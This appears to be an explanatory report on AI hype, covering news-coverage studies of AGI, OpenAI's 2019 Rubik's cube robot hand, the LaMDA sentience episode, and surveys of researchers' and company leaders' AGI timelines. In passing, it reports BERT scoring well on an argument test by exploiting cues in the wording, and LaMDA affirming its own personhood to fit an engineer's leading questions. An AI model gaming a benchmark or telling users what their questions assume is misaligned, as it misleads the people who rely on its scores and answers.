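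In a later paper, *What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2022) describe how British news outlets built up expectations of AI through the sources they chose and the comparisons they made. The result was what they call "a pseudo-artificial general intelligence", meaning a collection of technologies that together can solve nearly any problem. Readers who see AI presented as the answer to cancer one day and climate change the next may infer that one machine can do everything, even if no journalist claims it.

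This is the best case for the common belief that the media spread the idea of AGI, because it explains how they could have done so without using the term. But the paper is a close reading of articles and doesn't count how many of them work this way. It also covers only texts about the future, as Vicsek and colleagues point out. Such texts were a small minority in the American newspapers. And a reader can expect AI to be useful everywhere without expecting a machine with general intelligence.

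The academics who appear in the news often have company ties. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) counted how often 114 news outlets mentioned the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, from 1980 to September 2019. The 16% with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. In each country, ten people accounted for at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half of the specialists were never mentioned.

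Company ties may bring publicity, but companies also hire people who are already famous, and the data can't separate the two effects, according to the factsheet. Counting mentions also doesn't show what opinions people expressed. Some of the firmest statements that AGI was far off came from company leaders such as Hassabis, so a press that relies on company sources does not necessarily print predictions that AGI is near.

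### Before and after ChatGPT

The clearest figure for AGI itself comes from *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), which collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. The articles date from the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and the six months after it. The study left out sites that require a subscription, so it excludes the New York Times and the Washington Post but includes the Sun, the Daily Mail, the Daily Mirror and the New York Post. Five of the sites are Indian.

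In the first half, 15 articles mentioned AGI in some form, and in the second half, 100 did. The total number of articles also rose, from an average of 132 a month to 842, so the share mentioning AGI stayed at about 1.9%, which the researchers found somewhat unexpected. Someone who read the news in general would have come across AGI nearly seven times as often after ChatGPT as before, even though an article about AI was no more likely to mention it.

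The count includes articles that called AGI distant or absurd as well as those that called it imminent, so at most about one article in fifty presented AGI as near in those terms. The search could have missed a few, since it left out any article that discussed AGI without mentioning AI separately.

Most of the change was in discussion of danger. Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a risk, and found that the share of articles with at least one danger-related sentence about AI rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people then read 200 of these sentences from each half. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. The rise came partly from concrete worries about fraud and abuse and partly from vague references to "AI risks", whose share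 roughly doubled.

The researchers also looked for language that treats AI as a thinking or speaking being, which might suggest human-level intelligence without naming it. The share of such sentences fell from 3.2% to 2.3%. Before ChatGPT, more than a fifth of them came from articles in which a website shows what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 50 or 60. After the launch, the typical sentence described a chatbot that "said" something. The celebrity articles probably led few people to expect AGI. The chatbot sentences may have had more effect, but the study can't show whether they did.

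In *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) found a similarly practical emphasis outside the English-language press. They used software to sort 3,560 articles from 13 popular Brazilian outlets, published between July 2023 and February 2024, into topics by vocabulary. Uses of AI at work were the largest group, with 1,089 articles, followed by new products and how-to guides, with 632. Another 143 covered Altman's dismissal and return as head of OpenAI. None of the 15 topics they kept was AGI, although this method can miss a subject that comes up briefly in many articles.

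### A study that did find hype

Pedersen (2024) concluded instead, in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, that the coverage showed significant hype. She collected 71 articles from Canada's Globe and Mail and 20 from The Economist that mentioned ChatGPT up to 20 May 2023, then kept the 55 that contained words from a broad list related to education, including "learn" and "paper". She identified four themes: the overwhelming range of ChatGPT's abilities (27 articles), fear and threats to human existence (19), impending job losses (18), and human traits attributed to AI (6).

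Some of the coverage Pedersen quotes comes close to a claim about AGI or beyond. The Globe and Mail columnist Andrew Coyne wrote in May 2023 that people were on the way to building something "much, much smarter than ourselves". He gave no date, but he presented superintelligence as where the field was already heading. Much of the rest is about more everyday concerns. She counted 53 uses of "cheat" and its variants in the Globe and Mail articles, where much of the alarm was about students' essays.

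Her definition of hype explains much of the difference from Vicsek and colleagues. Pedersen counts exaggerated fear as well as exaggerated hope, so Coyne's column qualifies. Vicsek and colleagues count only exaggerated hope. They call exaggerated fear "doomsday hype" and suggest that later studies include it, since it seems to have grown after ChatGPT. Their finding about AGI doesn't depend on this definition, because they report separately that the term "AGI" and the threat to humanity were both rare.

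Pedersen read articles from the first six months of a product that was causing a sensation, whereas Vicsek and colleagues took a full year of AI coverage with no comparable event. Pedersen drew her themes from the articles and illustrated them with selected passages, several from opinion pieces and editorials. This is a reasonable way to show what hype sounded like, but a poor way to measure how common it was in the news. Her study is evidence that alarming claims about machine intelligence reached serious newspapers in 2023, which the American figures for 2021–22 couldn't have shown.

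Findings also depend on whether researchers analyze headlines or whole articles. Vicsek and colleagues note that there was so much coverage after ChatGPT that most analyses used headlines or parts of articles. Hernandes and Corsi cite a British study that found headlines sensationalist, alternating between presenting AI as a solution and warning of its dangers. Full texts tend to be calmer. For example, a 2017 AFP story had the subheading "Beginning of the end?", but the professor quoted below it answered no. An analysis of the headings alone would record the question and miss the answer. Both methods are still useful, since many people read only the headings.

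### What the counts leave out

None of these studies includes articles published after February 2024, so they can't show how news outlets covered GPT-5 in 2025 or OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived. By then, AGI was the subject of a company announcement that reporters had to cover. The 1.9% figure is for 2022 and 2023 and may no longer hold.

The Daily Mail was in the British sample and several tabloids were in Ryazanov's, but neither study gives a separate AGI figure for tabloids. None of the studies covers television, YouTube or podcasts, where a guest can talk about AGI for an hour without an editor cutting it. None measured what readers concluded, either, and Vicsek and colleagues caution that audiences rarely adopt a newspaper's framing unchanged.

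Social media may be the largest gap, because, by Rao's account, the people who claimed in 2020 that GPT-3 had general intelligence were on Twitter. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) analysed 6.8 million tweets in 14 languages, from GPT-3's release in June 2020 to May 2023. Roughly 371,000 were about GPT-3 and 411,000 about DALL-E.

English-language tweets about these tools were more positive than everyday English tweets, especially when they were about image generators, while Japanese, Chinese and Russian ones were less positive than usual. The researchers scored tone and sorted topics. Tweets announcing AGI and tweets admiring a picture would both have counted as positive, so the figures don't show how many of the 6.8 million tweets said that AGI was near.

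## How is AI hype produced, and by whom?

Researchers, companies, journalists, investors and sometimes critics all help produce AI hype, often without any of them making a false statement. A laboratory chooses a demonstration of its result, the company writes a post about it, reporters turn the post into stories, and readers share them. By the time the claim reaches investors and officials, it may no longer include the conditions under which it was true. OpenAI's 2019 Rubik's cube robot is a good case because OpenAI published its test results and a major newspaper had to correct its report.

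### The robot hand and the Rubik's cube

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) describes two neural networks trained entirely in simulation. One worked out the cube's position from camera images, and the other moved the fingers of a humanlike robot hand. The second was trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards for success.

A network trained only in a simulator often fails on a real robot, because the simulator gets friction and elasticity slightly wrong. OpenAI dealt with this by varying the simulated conditions. Training began with one simulated cube and hand. Each time the network reached a set level of performance, the software widened the range of cube sizes, weights, finger friction and other properties. The real hand could then adjust to conditions it had never met. It kept turning the cube when researchers put a rubber glove on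 the hand, tied some of its fingers together or poked it with a toy giraffe.

The network learned only how to hold and turn the cube. Kociemba's algorithm, a conventional program from 1992, worked out which faces to turn.

OpenAI tested its best version ten times on a fixed sequence of moves that included 26 quarter-turns of a face. The hand completed the whole sequence twice and at least half of it six times. OpenAI reported these results as a 20% success rate for the hardest scrambles and 60% for easier ones that need 15 turns. With only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the 20% rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

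The cube in those tests also had built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face by Bluetooth. When OpenAI relied on cameras alone, the hand got halfway in two of ten trials and never finished.

OpenAI's post disclosed much of this. It named Kociemba's algorithm and gave the 20% rate near the top, so the common complaint that OpenAI hid these facts is unfair. But it presented the sensor cube as one of several stepping stones towards a regular cube, and didn't mention that the hand had never completed the full sequence without the sensors. The post also included an unedited film of a successful solve, and a reader who only watched it wouldn't have known that most attempts at the hardest scrambles failed. The title was also a problem, because "solving" a Rubik's cube can mean working out the moves or physically making them, and most people think of the first.

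News stories appeared the same day. According to Liang and Kurenkov in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, OpenAI tended to show its work to journalists before most researchers had seen it, which left outside experts little time to object. Some reporters still got the main point right. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* had a misleading headline, but the article explained that the advance was more in dexterity than in solving the puzzle.

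A Washington Post headline said that OpenAI's robotic hand had learned to solve the puzzle unaided, "Just Like A Human". The story reported that OpenAI's researchers had not "explicitly programmed" the machine to do so. In fact, they had programmed the solution but not the finger movements. The Post later added a correction explaining that the research was about handling the cube, not solving the puzzle. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, said that the company had been contacting outlets to get such errors fixed.

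More careful reports also contained errors. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik’s Cube one-handed* explained clearly what the hand had and hadn't learned, but gave its training as more than 10,000 hours of simulation, when the real figure was about 13,000 simulated years. Ten thousand hours sounds like the practice time of a gifted musician, so the mistake made the network look like a far quicker learner than it was.

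The argument that followed was partly about motive. Gary Marcus called the post misleading, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism". Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but objected to "weapons-grade press releases" as the main way of spreading it. The Next Web pointed out that the misunderstanding undersold the work, because holding and turning an object in one hand is much harder for a machine than working out the moves. *FINGR* (2026), a recent project on the same task, has a subtitle that avoids the confusion, "Learning Dexterous Hand Control for Real-World Rubik's Cube Solving".

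### Sharing the story and acting on it

Corrections spread less widely on social media than the claims they correct. Marcus gave an example in *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* (The Gradient, 2019). The Economist had published an interview with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and described its answers as "unedited", but a journalist had chosen each answer from five for coherence and humour. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson tweeted that the answers were more coherent than those of many people, then posted a correction when he learned about the selection. In this single case, people retweeted the original about 75 times as often as the correction. Brynjolfsson later told Marcus that he didn't think GPT-2 was anything close to AGI.

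OpenAI's own staff also quoted selectively. Brockman tweeted a fairly kind verdict from a judge who had marked a GPT-2 essay in a competition without knowing who wrote it. Another judge had written that the essay didn't answer the question or present "a single novel idea".

Officials also hear the simplified version, sometimes directly from the companies. According to Marcus, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in April 2018 that AI would be able to deal with false news within five to ten years, and about a year later Facebook's chief technology officer was playing down hopes of quick progress. Misplaced trust in a product can also hurt people. Thais cites a tool that American hospitals widely used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside audit found that it missed most cases and raised many false alarms, despite its maker's performance claims.

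### Promises that attract money and people

Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology affect its development before anyone knows whether they are true. An announcement that a technology is coming gives investors a reason to fund it and engineers a reason to work on it. Competitors join in because they're afraid of missing out. Once enough money and careers depend on the promise, the people involved have to try to deliver it. This makes the promised outcome more likely, so even an exaggerated promise can help bring about part of what it described.

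OpenAI's robot hand followed a shorter version of this pattern. In 2017 the company set out to have the hand solve a Rubik's Cube because it thought such skills would lay the foundation for general-purpose robots. Its 2019 post about the hand ended with a note that the company was hiring. OpenAI later closed its robotics programme without having built general-purpose robots, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that a lack of data had held the programme back. The company turned to other approaches, including learning from human feedback, which it later used to train ChatGPT.

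Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI is the subject of "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, so nobody can check the promise now and no missed deadline can end it. Ordinary hype is about a particular product and collapses when that product disappoints. He also draws on research suggesting that vague technologies survive disappointment better than specific ones. If a new drug fails, its backers have little left to offer, whereas the backers of AGI can change what it will be used for or what the word means.

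He sees venture capital, which funds young companies that may never make a profit, as central to this. A venture fund can absorb many failures if one company grows enormously, so it has good reason to prefer huge, uncertain promises to modest, safe ones. He says investors openly encourage founders to overpromise. Sam Altman was an investor before he ran OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI arranged to raise up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round by any private technology start-up, while researchers still disagreed about what AGI meant.

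This explains well why funding comes before a product, but it is less convincing on whether the promises are empty. Many AGI forecasts give dates, so anyone can check them later. Belsunces Gonçalves himself quotes Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance by 2028 and a statement by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. He argues that the spread of dates keeps the hype alive, but forecasters who were honestly uncertain would also disagree. He describes AGI as technically unfeasible, although he cites researchers on both sides of that question. He also concedes that real results, such as the finding that larger models perform better and the success of ChatGPT, made the promises more believable.

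### When a contract depends on the word

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, but its rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. The term was vague but had legal consequences, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. Declaring it early would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, its largest backer, so Microsoft benefited from a definition that was hard to meet.

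According to press reports that Belsunces Gonçalves cites, the companies agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This is a strange measure of intelligence, because a company could pass it by selling a popular but limited product, and could fail it with a machine as capable as any person if competitors drove the price down. Lawyers had a practical reason to want it, however, since profits are easier to verify than whether a machine thinks.

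In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep rights to the models until 2032, even if AGI was declared before then. This reduced the reward for announcing AGI early. It also shows that financial interests can lead to more careful claims, because a company that stands to lose money from a loose claim will insist that somebody check it.

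### Researchers as producers

Thais puts much of the responsibility for AI hype on researchers and developers. They design the systems and the tests, and they write the first descriptions, which others copy. They also work in a field that private money dominates. Private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, and many leading academics receive support from technology companies. Funders expect quick results, which rewards researchers for exaggerating how new their work is and playing down its problems. Thais cites the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and used the score in its marketing.

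Honest work with poor tests probably produces more AI hype than cheating does. Researchers found that BERT, a Google language model, scored well on a test of understanding arguments by using statistical cues in the wording of the questions. The score was real, but it didn't measure how well BERT understood arguments.

Well-known researchers have also made bold public predictions. In 2016 Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously be better at the job within five years. In 2019 Marcus wrote in The Gradient that AI had not replaced any radiologists and that many parts of the world were short of them. Skeptics' forecasts can be just as wrong. In the same essay, Marcus mocked a 2015 report that Google was close to machines capable of natural conversation and wrote that these were still a long way off, but ChatGPT appeared three years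 later.

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied how a sound technical finding can turn into a claim about intelligence. They began with a paper that went viral in 2023. Its authors had given place names to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and recorded the numbers inside the network as it processed each one. They then looked for a simple formula that would turn those numbers into latitude and longitude. Such a formula, called a linear probe, multiplies the recorded numbers Z by a set of weights W, which the researchers choose to make this quantity small:

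‖ZW − C‖² + λ‖W‖²

C holds the true coordinates, and the second term stops the weights from becoming too large. The predicted places formed a recognisable map. The authors claimed that the model had learned a literal map of the world and was more than a "stochastic parrot", a system that only mimics patterns in its training text. They toned down these claims in a later version.

Altmeyer and colleagues extracted a rough world map from a small neural network that they had never trained. They took the coordinates of places in ten countries, blurred them by averaging them with random noise, added many columns of pure noise, and passed the result through the network, whose weights were random. They then fitted a probe to the network's output. Its predictions for places not used in the fitting were imperfect but clearly useful. They concluded that a map inside a network is no evidence of understanding.

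The experiment is a good warning, but it doesn't fully explain the original result. Altmeyer and colleagues put blurred coordinates into their network, so a probe could recover them, whereas Llama 2 received only names. To place "Nairobi" correctly, it must have learned something that connects the name to a location. An untrained network couldn't have done this, though it's debatable whether what Llama 2 learned should be called a map.

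Their second example used principal component analysis rather than a neural network. This is a standard way of compressing a table of figures into a few numbers, and economists often use it to summarise the interest rates on American government bonds. The first two numbers closely tracked the average rate and the gap between long-term and short-term rates, but nobody claims that the method understands the economy.

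The third experiment used a language model that other researchers had trained to sort US Federal Reserve statements by whether they favoured higher or lower interest rates. Altmeyer and colleagues fitted probes that predicted inflation from the model's internal numbers about as accurately as simple forecasts from past values. Then they made up sentences about rising and falling numbers of birds, including one about bringing the number of doves back to target to avoid "dovelation". The probe predicted high inflation when there were more birds and low inflation when there were fewer, much as it did for prices but somewhat less strongly. This suggests that the probe was responding to the wording. It also had to give an inflation figure for any sentence, because it could not mark a sentence as irrelevant.

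Altmeyer and colleagues also explain why experts see human qualities in model output. In a 1944 experiment, people watched simple moving shapes and described them as characters in a story. People are much more tempted to do this when a machine produces language, and AI researchers are under professional pressure to show that they understand the machine. Altmeyer and colleagues want researchers to assume that a model is reproducing qualities of its training data until someone proves that it has AGI.

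### Mitchell's four fallacies

In *Why AI is harder than we think*, Melanie Mitchell (2022), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that four common mistakes make people overestimate progress in AI.

The first fallacy she describes is that narrow AI lies on a continuum with general AI, so that every improvement is a step towards AGI. She takes the idea from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called it the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. OpenAI made this kind of claim when it wrote that human-level dexterity was "on the path" to general-purpose robots.

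The second mistake is to assume that the same tasks are easy or hard for machines as for people. Picking up a cup feels easy because we aren't aware of the complicated processing behind it. Anyone who thought working out the puzzle was the impressive part of the robot hand made this mistake.

The third is the use of human words for what programs do, which Mitchell calls "the lure of wishful mnemonics". TechTalks' *4 key misunderstandings in AI* (2021) gives "learn", "understand", "read" and "think" as examples. These words are convenient shorthand, but they suggest the software works like a mind.

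The fourth is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a computer with enough processing power and the right software could match it without a body. In her lecture slides, Mitchell quotes Hinton as saying that reading documents at a human level would probably need trillions of connections, as the brain has, and that the hardware people would fix the shortfall.

The second and third are plainly mistakes in reasoning. The first and fourth are closer to disputed theories, and calling them fallacies doesn't refute them. On the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Why AI is harder than we think*, one reader objected that GPT-3 looks like a step towards general intelligence because it can pick up new tasks from a few examples. The reader also argued that the second point could support optimism about AI, since mathematics and physics might turn out to be easy for machines, as chess and Go did.

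### LaMDA and the word "understands"

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, is the clearest case of someone being misled by such words. He was testing whether LaMDA, Google's conversational language model, would produce hateful language. In June 2022 he told the Washington Post that he believed LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. He published conversations in which he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. LaMDA agreed and wrote that it was a person.

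A model trained to continue conversations plausibly tends to give answers that fit the question's assumptions. That same month, the researcher and writer Janelle Shane asked GPT-3 what it was like to be a squirrel, and it described an enjoyable life of running and jumping. The reply was as fluent as LaMDA's, but nobody took it as evidence about GPT-3 itself.

The word "understands" can blur three different claims about a chatbot. It may mean only that the chatbot's answer fitted the question, that the chatbot has some internal model of the situation, which researchers can test, or that it grasped the question with awareness, as a person does. Lemoine had good evidence that the answers fitted, and he concluded from this that the chatbot was aware.

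Google said its specialists had reviewed Lemoine's evidence that LaMDA was sentient and found that it did not support his claim, and the company dismissed him in July. But Agüera y Arcas, then a Google vice-president, wrote in The Economist the week the story broke that he had increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent when he used LaMDA. Lemoine seems to have been sincere, and he lost his job over the claim, so hype doesn't require anyone to profit from it. Thais worries less about claims of sentience, which people mostly rejected quickly, than about the much more common claim that language models understand and reason.

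### Are warnings of danger a form of advertising?

AI companies can promote their technology through fear as well as hope, Kristian Kersting, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, argued to the news agency AFP in 2025. He said the heads of these companies describe the technology as so dangerous that only they can be trusted to handle it, which makes everybody else dependent on them. Warning that a product could end the world also presents it to investors as extremely powerful.

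Some events fit this description. In 2019 OpenAI at first held back the full version of GPT-2 because of possible misuse, which drew much attention to the model. Belsunces Gonçalves points to Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers a way to prove one's identity in a world full of AI. One of Altman's companies thus sells protection against problems that another helps to create. Belsunces Gonçalves also thinks that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. But he wrongly places an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems six days after Altman warned the US Senate about AI in May 2023. The letter came out in March, nearly two months earlier, so Altman's testimony can't have prompted it.

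The main reply to Kersting is that many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the risks. Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine that the world should shut down the development of advanced AI. The theory that warnings are marketing works best for executives who warn of danger and keep building, and even they may believe what they say. A warning is harder to dismiss as marketing if following it would cost the speaker money.

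People with no product to sell can also gain from alarm about AI. Thais notes that companies working on AI safety have attracted massive funding, while groups dealing with the harms of existing systems receive relatively little. These motives don't determine whether a warning is correct, since people can profit from true statements as well as false ones.

Warnings of this kind spread easily on social media. Altmeyer and colleagues cite a study of which AI risks spread widely online. Predictions by people with authority, such as Stephen Hawking's remarks in a 2014 interview, set off waves of sharing, while actual harm, such as a death in a Tesla driving on autopilot, did not.

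### Critics who inflate the technology

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, argued in 2021 that critics often produce hype themselves, which he called "criti-hype". They accept a company's claims about what its product can do but predict a terrible future instead of a wonderful one, so the public still hears that the product works. For example, a writer who warns that language models will soon replace all journalists has accepted the sales pitch. Readers may then worry that the models write too well, when the actual problem is that they make things up.

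Writers can reasonably ask what would happen if a system worked as promised. Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype applies when they drop the "if" and assume that the system will work as promised.

Critics can also exaggerate in the other direction. Some critics of the Rubik's cube project wrote that the hand dropped the cube 80% of the time. The hand failed in 80% of the hardest trials, but OpenAI also counted a trial as a failure when the hand ran out of time.

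## When do researchers expect AGI, and does industry differ?

In the most recent large surveys, AI researchers' middle estimates for when machines will outperform people at nearly all work range from 2042 to 2098, depending on the question. The heads of the leading AI companies have mostly named dates between 2026 and 2035. Surveys have found much smaller differences between academic and industry researchers overall, but few have reached many people at the companies that build the most powerful systems.

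### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys on this question. It emails people who have published at leading AI conferences and asks when they expect high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than AGI because machines must beat people rather than match them, at physical as well as mental work.

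Other respondents get a question about occupations instead of tasks. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the first survey went to 1,634 authors, of whom 21% replied. The predicted date for AI to be able to do every task hardly changed over the next six years, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes an October 2023 survey in which that date was twelve years earlier than in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released between those two surveys.

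AI Impacts collected the answers to its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024, before GPT-5 was released, and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gave the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%), then removed people it had invited by mistake. It thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it took its names.

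When only 10% of people reply to a survey, they may differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups of AI specialists, and people working on AGI were the most likely to reply. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) pointed out that only 29 of their 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. AI Impacts looked for this bias in 2023 and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This is reassuring, but people with strong views about AGI may still have been more likely to reply within each group.

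### Every task or every occupation

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. In all four surveys it was much later, by 77 years in 2016 and 56 years in 2024. Different people answered the two questions, so the respondents did not contradict themselves, but the two sets of answers can't both be a good guide to what the profession believes.

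AI Impacts says it doesn't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that "every task" is abstract, so researchers may think of the sort of problem computers already handle, whereas a question about occupations makes them picture a surgeon or a plumber at work. A headline saying that researchers expect human-level AI by 2042 leaves out the answers of everyone who was asked about occupations.

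*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a second variation in wording. AI Impacts gives some respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asks for the year, while it gives others a year and asks for the probability. People with consistent beliefs should give equivalent answers either way, but the 2026 review reports that results differ substantially when the framing changes.

Confusion about a question's wording can also arise when the answers are reported. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies predictions, gave experts several descriptions of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description when 2030 came. The average answer for the rapid description was 23%, which the institute first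 reported as a 23% chance that it would come true. But an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, and that most would choose other descriptions, would also answer 23%. The institute corrected the wording after readers of *Introducing LEAP*, its post on the survey, pointed this out.

### What a single date leaves out

AI Impacts gets its headline date by fitting a curve to each person's answers. The curve F_i(t) gives the probability that person i assigns to the event happening by year t. It then averages the curves of all N respondents:

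F(t) = (1/N) · Σ F_i(t)

The published date is the year when F(t) reaches 0.5. Suppose that 49 out of 100 researchers were certain that the machines would arrive in 2030 and 51 were certain of 2100. F(t) would stay at 0.49 from 2030 until 2100, so the published date would be 2100. If two of the 51 switched to 2030, the published date would also move to 2030. Neither date would show how divided the researchers were.

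Researchers' forecasts cover a very wide range. In 2023 their combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Only the boldest company leaders were naming a date as early as 2027.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published by AI Impacts, proposes reporting two points on the forecast curve instead of a single year. Combining the questions about tasks and occupations gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range reflects the researchers' answers more accurately than a single year would.

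### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a fixed panel every month, which lets it track how members' views change and later check who was right. At launch, the panel's experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

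In April and May 2026 the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as an AI system on sale to the public that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Today's chatbots are cheap enough for many tasks, but the first condition is far harder to meet than matching an average person.

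In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 applies only if the panel does come to agree before 2100. Multiplying the two answers gives the overall chance:

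- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

On these figures, the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until sometime between 2050 and 2065. The calculation is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The question was also about when the panel would agree that AGI existed, and panelists who dislike the term might not agree until years after others were convinced.

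### The AAAI survey and the question of scaling

Of the 475 people who answered a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). About 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to Teun van der Weij in a short post on the forum LessWrong (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). He also notes that 77% would put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

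The 76% are predicting the limits of a method. AAAI did not ask them when AGI would come or whether it would come by another route. A researcher who thinks one new idea is needed and will arrive next year and one who expects no AGI for a century would both belong in the 76%. The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. Companies now train language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which one respondent might call scaling and another a new approach.

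TechSpot's headline, *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, goes further than the survey, since scaling might still be worth the money as one part of a method that works. The article quotes Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who contributed to the report. His complaint is about priorities and implies no date for AGI. He said the vast spending on scaling, without comparable efforts to understand what was going on, had always seemed misplaced to him.

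In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) on the Romanian site Playtech. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, for a total of 66%. But 52% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held this view while also saying that AGI already existed or was at most five years away.

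The survey is weak evidence about researchers as a whole because it had so few respondents and Cybernews does not explain how it found them. It does show that a researcher can expect AGI soon and still doubt that current methods are enough.

### What company leaders have predicted

| Speaker | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | 50% chance of AGI by 2028 |
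| Elon Musk, xAI and Tesla | December 2024 | AI increasingly likely to surpass any single person by the end of 2025, and perhaps everyone combined by 2027 or 2028 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI probably during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
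| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Something one could reasonably call AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer five |

Hassabis was forecasting a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, while Amodei described something closer to superintelligence. Amodei still gave the earlier date, so their different definitions don't explain why they disagree.

Legg made his estimate six years before AlphaGo Zero, when hardly anyone was investing in AGI. It leaves a 50% chance that AGI will come after 2028 or never, which people tend to forget when they repeat it.

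### Are there two camps?

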